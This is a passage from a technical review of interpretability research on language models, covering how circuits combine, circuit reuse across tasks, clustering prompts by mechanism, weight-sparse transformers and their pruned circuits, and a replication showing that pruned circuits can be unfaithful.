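| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The full model gave the right output at least 94% of the time on these six tasks. They are a favourable case for combining circuits because they share obvious steps. For example, repeating a string means copying it twice.

The researchers found a circuit for each operation by learning a mask, much as Chang and Bergen did, but over individual activations instead of weights. They set every activation outside the circuit to its average over prompts for that circuit's own task. As a check, they ran the search on four tiny transformers compiled from hand-written programs, and it recovered exactly the neurons the programs use.

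The circuits kept between about 13% of the activations, for copying, and 39%, for joining two strings in reverse order. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy, but the copy circuit could do little else. It went on copying when given a swap prompt, so its agreement with the full model was 0.64 out of 1 over the whole output but 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying require different symbols.

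To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues took the union of their masks, which kept an activation's computed value if either circuit included it. They replaced every other activation with its average on the first circuit's task, so the order of the circuits can affect the result. The table shows accuracy for three of these unions.

| Union | First circuit's task | Second circuit's task | A task that improved |
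|---|---|---|---|
| Swap + repeat | Swap: 94% alone, 84% in the union | Repeat: 86% alone, 0% in the union | Reverse: 27% and 12% alone, 56% in the union |
| Reverse + echo | Reverse: 96% alone, 80% in the union | Echo: 93% alone, 6% in the union | Shift: 0% and 0% alone, 15% in the union |
| Shift + echo | Shift: 95% alone, 56% in the union | Echo: 93% alone, 46% in the union | Copy: 16% and 83% alone, 94% in the union |

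Joining the repeat and reverse circuits produced the most striking gain. The union performed the echo task correctly 78% of the time, compared with 6% for the repeat circuit alone and 0% for the reverse circuit alone. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reached 33% accuracy on the shift task, but it was only 45% accurate at reversing, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone.

Mondorf and colleagues plausibly see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity in the network. But the full model can already do all these tasks, and a union switches on more of it than either circuit alone, so some of the ability may return simply because more of the model is running. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations would help separate the two explanations.

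The gains are also not what one would predict from adding the behaviours. Echo outputs the string with its last symbol doubled, which is not an obvious combination of repeating and reversing. The union of the swap and repeat circuits lost all ability at one of those two tasks and got better at a third. If circuits summed in Chang and Bergen's sense, it would do both swap and repeat.

A likely reason for the losses is that the union with swap changes activations outside the repeat circuit, even though it contains every activation inside it. The repeat circuit had only worked with those outside activations fixed at values typical of repeat prompts. In the union, some of them are live and the rest are fixed at values typical of swap prompts. In the two unions with the largest losses, the circuit that did worse was the one whose averages were missing. Running each union in both orders would show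 how much of the loss comes from this.

The order does not matter with zero ablation, because the replacement value is zero for every task. However, the circuits that Mondorf and colleagues found this way for the single-string operations were less faithful to the full model.

Differences in circuit size can cause a separate problem. *CircuitTree* (2026) combines circuits for recognising speech sounds in HuBERT, a speech model. Some of these circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, and a plain union behaves like the denser circuit. The paper therefore rescales the masks. It also proposes merging them one matrix at a time, joining two masks only if both circuits still perform nearly as well as they did separately. This is a sensible precaution because it catches interference during merging rather than after the whole union has failed.

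### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The separate effects of the parts may not add up to their combined effect, even when the ablation values cause no problems. Chen and colleagues describe AND gates, which need both inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, in which each input contributes separately.

They illustrate the gates with a toy transformer in which two attention heads, A and B, feed one unit. Each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated, except that B outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, the unit computes

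$$\text{AND: } \max(0,x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\max(0,1-x), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \max(0,x)$$

The last two columns of the table add up what a researcher would measure by testing one head at a time.

| Gate | Neither head | A only | B only | Both heads | Total gain from adding each head alone | Total loss from removing each head alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
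| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Adding heads one at a time misses the AND gate but detects the OR gate, while removing them one at a time does the reverse. When either test detects one of these gates, it attributes the entire effect to each head. Only the ADDER gate gives the same results in both tests, 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

The failure to sum can be written as a single number. If $f$ is the output with a given set of parts active, the interaction between A and B is

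$$I = f(A \cup B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\emptyset)$$

The interaction between A and B is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. The same formula works when A and B are whole circuits and $f$ is a partial model's score on ordinary text, but computing it requires running the model with neither circuit, with A alone, with B alone and with both.

If researchers restore circuits one by one, the order doesn't change the final performance gap, but it can affect how much of the improvement each circuit seems to provide. When two circuits have an AND relation, the whole improvement appears when researchers add the second, whichever that is. When they have an OR relation, it appears when researchers add the first. A chart of the loss after each addition would therefore be a poor guide to how much each circuit contributes.

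Chen and colleagues found all three types of gate in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to return about the same number of connections, or some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

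The AND gates mostly joined different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head. The OR gates mostly joined interchangeable parts, such as several induction heads feeding the same S-inhibition head. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output. This offers some support for combining parts by addition, but the researchers measured it within circuits for single narrow tasks.

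Chen and colleagues also suggest that the gates could help when two circuits conflict. Suppose one task needs a connection and another works only without it. If the connection is one input to an OR gate in the first task, researchers can remove it and the first task will still work through the other input. They leave testing this to future work.

The three toy gates don't explain why the repeat circuit fell from 86% to 0% in a union, because switching on another head never lowers their output. Such a loss requires either a part that works against the behaviour, as the negative name movers do, or a change in the values that surround the circuit. A search on repeat prompts alone is unlikely to detect such interference from the swap circuit, because it ends up fixing the swap circuit's other activations at their averages.

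### Parts that turn up in every task

The union of two circuits adds less than expected if they are largely the same. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured how often this happens in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a short passage, and two sets of school science questions.

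For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the parts of the model by estimated importance and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, which they call components, and another from individual MLP neurons. They ranked the parts with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed.

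Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit $C_i$ that belongs to the task's circuit $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

High reuse means that a task's circuit describes most of the task's prompts well. To measure the specificity gap, the researchers removed the task's own circuit, recorded the drop in accuracy, and subtracted the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that removing the task's own circuit lowers accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

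| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap with zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are therefore stable across prompts but nearly the same for every task, whereas neuron circuits vary both between tasks and between prompts for the same task. This pattern holds for both ranking methods and both kinds of ablation, so it is unlikely to come from one arbitrary choice of method.

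The component result is easiest to understand in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% is 24 components. Nearly all of the components EAP-IG selects are MLP layers, whatever the task. Removing most of a model's MLP layers will break it on any task, so the lack of a gap in the Gemma models isn't surprising. But the gap is just as small in the Llama models, where attention heads make up between half and three-quarters of each circuit.

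Removing only the parts that two tasks share caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing the parts found only in one task's circuit usually hurt the other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception. When the researchers removed the parts found only in its circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP layers and three attention heads). One of the heads gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it was mostly idle. Another attended to whatever the prompt was about, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in an indirect-object sentence. The overlap between addition and science questions is better explained by components that every task needs than by a shared algorithm,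 although researchers have often taken shared components as evidence of one.

The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, meaning that they shared 23% of all the components found in either circuit. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits from different papers could therefore differ mainly because the researchers used different search methods.

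### What this means for assembly

When two tasks' component circuits are combined, the first may already contain most of the second's components. In Gemma 2 2B, a second task's EAP-IG circuit would add only two to four new components on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, it would add 25 to 32, roughly as many as the two circuits share. The first circuit would probably account for most of the improvement in the partial model, whichever task it came from, because it would already include the shared components.

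A better approach might be to add the shared parts once, as part of the base, and test the smaller task-specific sets on top. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetwork may contain some of these shared parts, since removing it also damages everything the model does. But the shared parts in Llama 3.2 3B include half of its 28 MLP layers, and nobody has explained what those layers compute. A base that included those layers whole would work much better than bigrams but leave much more unexplained.

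Neuron circuits have the opposite problem, because few of the top neurons for a prompt are reused across the task. In a model with 230,000 neurons, the top 10% for each prompt is about 23,000 neurons, and at 3.9% reuse only about 900 of those belong to the task's circuit. Covering the rest would mean adding more neurons for each new prompt. If every prompt used a random 10% of the neurons, ten prompts would together use 65% of them and twenty would use 88%. Real circuits overlap more than random ones, so the combined circuit would grow more slowly, but over many prompts it could still approach the size of the full model.

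The 10% cut-off probably includes many neurons with little effect, which would lower reuse. But reuse was far lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size the researchers tried, from 1% to 30%. More uniform prompts may make the problem easier. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement worked across all the test pairs, though those sentences followed only four patterns.

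Li and Subramani found little reuse across prompts in circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, even though each latent is supposed to represent one concept that many prompts can share. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and more than 90% for components. The latent circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and roughly a tenth of the size.

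The latents shared across a task's prompts can leave out those the model needs to answer correctly, as happened in the indirect-object task. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across its prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. These per-prompt sets were several times larger than the shared set, so some of the extra damage comes from size. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the right name vary with the prompt.

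These experiments cover fairly small models and short answers, and larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific. The main results all come from tests of necessity, not sufficiency.

### How to divide the tasks

Reuse and specificity both depend on what counts as one task, and researchers usually define tasks before they look inside the model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the division is wrong by mixing equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searching for a single circuit.

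One pair of tasks was addition and "entity binding", which means naming what is in one of several boxes whose contents are listed in the prompt. The table shows normalised faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits with 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
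| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's task, even though neither specialised circuit could do the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. So the search had combined parts of two circuits, which the faithfulness scores did not show.

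The result held for most but not all task pairs. With edge attribution patching, a simpler method, the mixed circuit for the same pair scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

Rai and colleagues present this as a warning that a faithful circuit may contain several mechanisms. It is also encouraging for assembly, because two circuits can work in one partial model without using more edges than either did alone. Mondorf and colleagues' unions did much worse, probably for two reasons. First, a search that covers both tasks can leave out parts that help one and harm the other. Second, Rai and colleagues' tests filled the ablated connections with values from an altered version of the same prompt, so those values always suited the current task. A partial model running on its own would have no full model to supply them.

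The researchers then asked whether a similar mixture can go unnoticed within a single task. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing details such as the number of names, the word order or the position of the box in question. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit performed worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

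Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the last box. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred in every case.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are decent evidence of different mechanisms. The one-way failures are more ambiguous, since one circuit may contain the other. The overlap between circuits did little to distinguish these cases. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for one-way failures and 0.54 for pairs that transferred fully.

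Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by what happens inside the model before searching for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. Estimate the importance of every edge for each prompt.
2. Mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

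On mixtures of different tasks, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task, without using labels. Within tasks, it separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. But the groups' circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four of those pairs, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splitting. The researchers also set the number of groups within each task in advance.

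The approach could be useful for ordinary text, which has no task labels. Its groups are still hypotheses about mechanisms, and the researchers leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. A rebuilt model that ran a different circuit for each group would need a way to choose between circuits, and that choice would also need explaining.

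## Weight-sparse transformers and their pruned circuits

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to separate partly because the models are dense, meaning that each neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the model instead of the search method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They explained some of the resulting circuits down to single weights. A replication later found that their extraction method can also produce convincing circuits that the model doesn't use.

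Weight-sparse training is meant to reduce superposition, the hypothesised tendency of dense models to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. When connections are scarce, spreading a concept out uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training should favour keeping each concept in one place.

### Training with mostly zero weights

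Most of the models have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. The researchers trained them on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. At each training step, they apply a gradient update to every weight, then keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to be kept.

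The share of weights the researchers keep starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limit activations, allowing only about a quarter of the values at each point in a layer to be nonzero.

Each model has one dense part, a table with a score for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary. The model adds the current token's row to its final logits, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise bigram statistics. The pruning masks don't cover this table, so every pruned circuit runs on top of a bigram predictor. This is close to the arrangement Chang and Bergen proposed, except that the researchers built in the bigram part rather than finding it inside a trained model.

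### Pruning to a single task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value vector, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These units are small, so a neuron with one input and one output counts as three nodes and two edges.

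To find a circuit, the researchers give each node an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and replace its activation $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the pretraining text. Gradient descent adjusts the $\tau_i$ to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. Unlike the mask in the bigram search, which hardened gradually, this one is strictly on or off throughout. Gradient descent can still train it because the researchers substitute the slope of a sigmoid when they compute gradients.

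The researchers then choose the number of nodes at which the loss is 0.15 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The pruned models are often badly calibrated, so they also fit a scale and a shift to the logits, though they are unsure whether this is justified in general. The search is sensitive to its settings, and they run 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task.

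Gao and colleagues take averages over general Python code rather than task prompts, which makes their test stricter than the original one for the indirect-object circuit. They also prefer mean ablation to pasting in values from a paired prompt. Both prompts in a set-or-string pair use the same variable name, so pasting would supply the name even without the parts that copy it, and the search would miss those parts.

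### Closing a string

After `print("hello`, the model must choose between `")` and `')`. The tokeniser treats an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the embedding of the opening token. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. The other, the quote-type neuron, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
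2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
3. The head uses the quote type as its value and copies it to the last position.
4. A positive value there raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

As an invented example, suppose the attention score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at the 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or 95%. If the quote type is $+1$ for double and $-1$ for single, the head writes about $+0.95$ or $-0.95$.

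The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It still does the task almost perfectly when everything else is mean-ablated. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also reports that the model fails when researchers delete these edges. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nearly a quarter of them. In a dense model, each of these components would have thousands of connections.

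The researchers also checked one of the head's output nodes on ordinary code. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this node because it was unusually clean. The 12-node circuit can't fully explain this behaviour. The head can still attend to the opening quote after a string closes, so something outside the circuit must switch the signal off. Even a very complete explanation of the task therefore leaves out part of what these nodes do on other text.

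### Counting brackets

In a second task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. Each opening bracket writes to three coordinates of the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 combines these into a single value. The head's queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and outputs an average:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j$$

Here $b_j$ is roughly 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ is the number of tokens so far. A head in layer 4 uses $d$ as its query. This head has an attention sink, an extra term that absorbs its attention when no token scores highly enough. The sink acts as a threshold, so the head raises the logit of `]]` only when $d$ is large.

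Averaging is a poor way to count, and the researchers used this weakness to predict two mistakes. The table illustrates both mistakes with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | $d$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |
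| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

The unpruned model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. The unpruned model's mistakes are some of the best evidence for any of the circuits, because the prediction was about new inputs and the researchers tested it with every part of the model running. A circuit that existed only because of pruning would be unlikely to predict such specific failures.

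The published description has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers did some of the simplification by hand. They removed an attention layer that repeats the count and scaled up another part to compensate, after checking that the two signals were nearly proportional. They also left out 11 attention coordinates and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections to the rest of the model. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

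A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. A later head uses that name to retrieve the type. The researchers could only partly explain this circuit. Each of the three circuits took about a day of one researcher's time, and the researchers had chosen these tasks because the circuits looked simple.

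### Smaller circuits and what they cost

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. This held across the range of target losses tested.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the language modelling worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the language modelling better. Training can arrange the connections in more ways in a wider model, and each neuron ends up with fewer of them. But the researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as an open problem in November 2026.

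Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units that can skip scattered zeros. Training is even less efficient because the gradient calculation stays dense and many neurons stop being active. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to build leading models this way. They hope instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look in them for mechanisms that larger dense models share.

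### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model helps explain an existing dense model only if the two compute in similar ways. Gao and colleagues tried to ensure this by training a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one and connecting the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts it back.

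Training adds three terms to the usual loss. One penalises inaccurate conversions by the bridges. The other two measure the KL divergence between the predictions of hybrid runs and those of the dense model. A hybrid run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. A four-layer model has eight places to cross, which allow 256 mixtures of sparse and dense layers, but the researchers trained only on runs that cross once.

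The researchers tested the bridges by editing a single node in the sparse model and mapping the change onto the dense model's activations. In one test, they took a double-quoted string and changed the quote-type signal to its single-quote value, which sharply increased the dense model's probability of a single quote. In the other, they edited a signal for lines that should end in a colon, such as `while True`. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

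These edits show that some directions in the two models correspond, but not how much of the dense model's behaviour the sparse one reproduces. To measure that, researchers would need the performance gap of the hybrid runs on ordinary code, ideally including runs that cross between the models many times, where small conversion errors could build up.

### A replication finds unfaithful circuits

Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research training scheme, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong as *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The models had two layers and were trained on simple children's stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, and a version of the indirect-object task with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".

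The original finding mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks, though on the third only two of the three sparse models did, and by less. The circuits also looked interpretable. But four further results suggest that they can misrepresent the model:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the right answer to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, so that "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
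- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head involved in the pronoun task attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because its value nodes respond almost only to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responds positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the circuit. Another detects questions in the circuit but not in the full model.
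- **Different generalisation.** In the indirect-object prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore match the pronoun to the first name or just choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. On prompts with two people of the same gender, many of those circuits almost always gave the wrong pronoun, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

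The nonsense result is less surprising given how many circuits are possible. Even 10,000 candidate nodes allow more than $10^{87}$ sets of 30. The mask is also trained on the task's answers rather than the full model's predictions, so pruning can produce a behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Training the mask to copy the full model would rule out the nonsense task, but it wouldn't solve the generalisation problem, because the good and bad rules give the same answers on every prompt used for pruning.

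Drori's replication shows that small size, low loss and a readable diagram are not enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. It doesn't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, because Drori used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The confirmed predictions of when the bracket counter fails are good evidence that at least that published circuit is broadly right. Drori blames the pruning method for the unfaithful circuits, not sparse training itself.

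Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with real ones from other texts. They argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unusual activations should hurt a circuit more often than help it. The replication identified one way ablation can systematically help a circuit.

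### The layer-norm effect

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before each part reads it, takes this form in OpenAI's sparse models:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Pruning removes many contributions to $h$ and makes it smaller, so normalisation magnifies whatever is left.

Suppose the full model's final vector has size 10, and many nodes together contribute 5 in the direction that favours the right answer. Normalisation divides by the vector's size, leaving a signal of 0.5. A pruned circuit might keep a tenth of that contribution, 0.5, in a vector of size 1. Dividing by 1 leaves the signal at 0.5, so the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. If the circuit's contribution were divided by the full model's 10 instead, the signal would be 0.05.

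Drori tested this by saving the full model's divisors and using them in the pruned circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts. The new circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one. Using the saved divisors therefore removes an unfair advantage in the search but does not make the resulting circuits reliably faithful.

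One commenter on the post was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had usually found the opposite, but thought the evidence of nodes changing roles was very clear. A second commenter had seen similar problems in a different kind of circuit. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can produce almost any result by removing nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. The second commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which unwanted nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't rely on all of them being absent.

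A third commenter objected that finding a usable screw in a heap of random metal doesn't mean a real screw has no purpose. The commenter was referring to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that large random networks contain small ones that can learn a task well. The reply was that those small networks still need training, whereas masking alone can produce working networks from random weights, and the commenter conceded the point. The analogy still has some force, because the bigram search's success on random parts doesn't prove that trained parts do nothing.

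Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied several of these lessons to vision transformers, which classify images. The study removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained models and compared the circuits behind 100 image classes. It trained the circuit masks to reproduce each model's own decisions and kept the layer-normalisation divisor at or above its value in the full model. It compared circuits only when they were equally faithful to their models.

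Under these conditions, the circuits in the pruned models had about one-third or one-ninth as many weights but slightly more nodes. They had fewer weights only because the whole model did. These were image models that became sparse after training, so the result doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, whose models learned with sparse weights from early on. But Gao and colleagues' 16-fold figure counts edges, and some of that reduction could also arise because the whole model has fewer weights. The replication found fewer nodes on two of its tasks, though with the flawed pruning method.

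### What single weights do across all text

Every circuit so far depends on a chosen task and on switching off most of the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided both by studying one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model. They asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters anywhere in text like the training data.

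They set the weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the surrounding text to a language model. It wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To test a function $f$, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ was true:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

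They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where $f$ was false, and called the recovery in that case the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats, and keeping it where $f$ is true leaves 0.0001 of that increase, recovery is 90%. If keeping it everywhere else leaves 0.0008, the inverse is 20% and the score is 0.8. To pass, a description needed a score of at least 0.75 and could apply to at most half of all positions. A function that picked positions at random could therefore score only about 0.5.

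The researchers scored each description on the text it was based on, on new text, and on ten more samples. The last test required the average score to be reliably above the threshold for an interpretable weight. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
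| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models do far better than the dense ones on the strictest test, which gives the most useful comparison. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12–31%, which doesn't match any of these columns. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample.

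Weights with larger effects were easier to describe, and about a quarter of the most important weights in the sparse models passed. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change how the four models ranked.

Some failures probably reflect the limits of the descriptions. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best function scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when functions could also use the previous eight tokens. Such functions would still fail to describe a weight that depends on the subject of a paragraph.

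The descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The test also restores the original weight at the chosen positions, so even a perfect score doesn't mean anyone could rebuild the weight from its description. The result is still encouraging for sparse models because it doesn't depend on a learned mask or the layer-norm effect, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test.

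### Getting sparse structure more cheaply

Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the cost of training sparse models from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model and approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i z_i B_i, \qquad z_i = hA_i$$

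Here $h$ is the input, $A_i$ is a column of $A$ and $B_i$ is a row of $B$. Each unit $i$ reads a few coordinates of the input through $A_i$ and writes to a few coordinates of the output through $B_i$, so researchers can remove it without changing the other terms. The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise errors on inputs the model receives, because a sparse product can't be accurate in every direction.

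When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time, their method needed less than 1% as much data as the trained alternatives they compared it with. Circuits of these units usually needed fewer connections to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. They tested this in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but the large-model result is limited because they replaced only one matrix at a time and left the rest dense. In GPT-2 small they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices together, but the errors built up and they had to retrain the remaining values.

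Other papers use extra training to change how an existing model works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention sparse while keeping the original pretraining loss, and reports much simpler circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) concentrates the circuit for one behaviour. In both cases, the altered model may not compute things as the original did.

*Sparse Transformer* limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of nonzero weights. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active at a time. Making the layers about 2.3 times wider makes up for cutting the limit from 64 active neurons to eight. Descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. But each active neuron still has dense connections, so researchers can't trace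 them directly as they can in a weight-sparse model.

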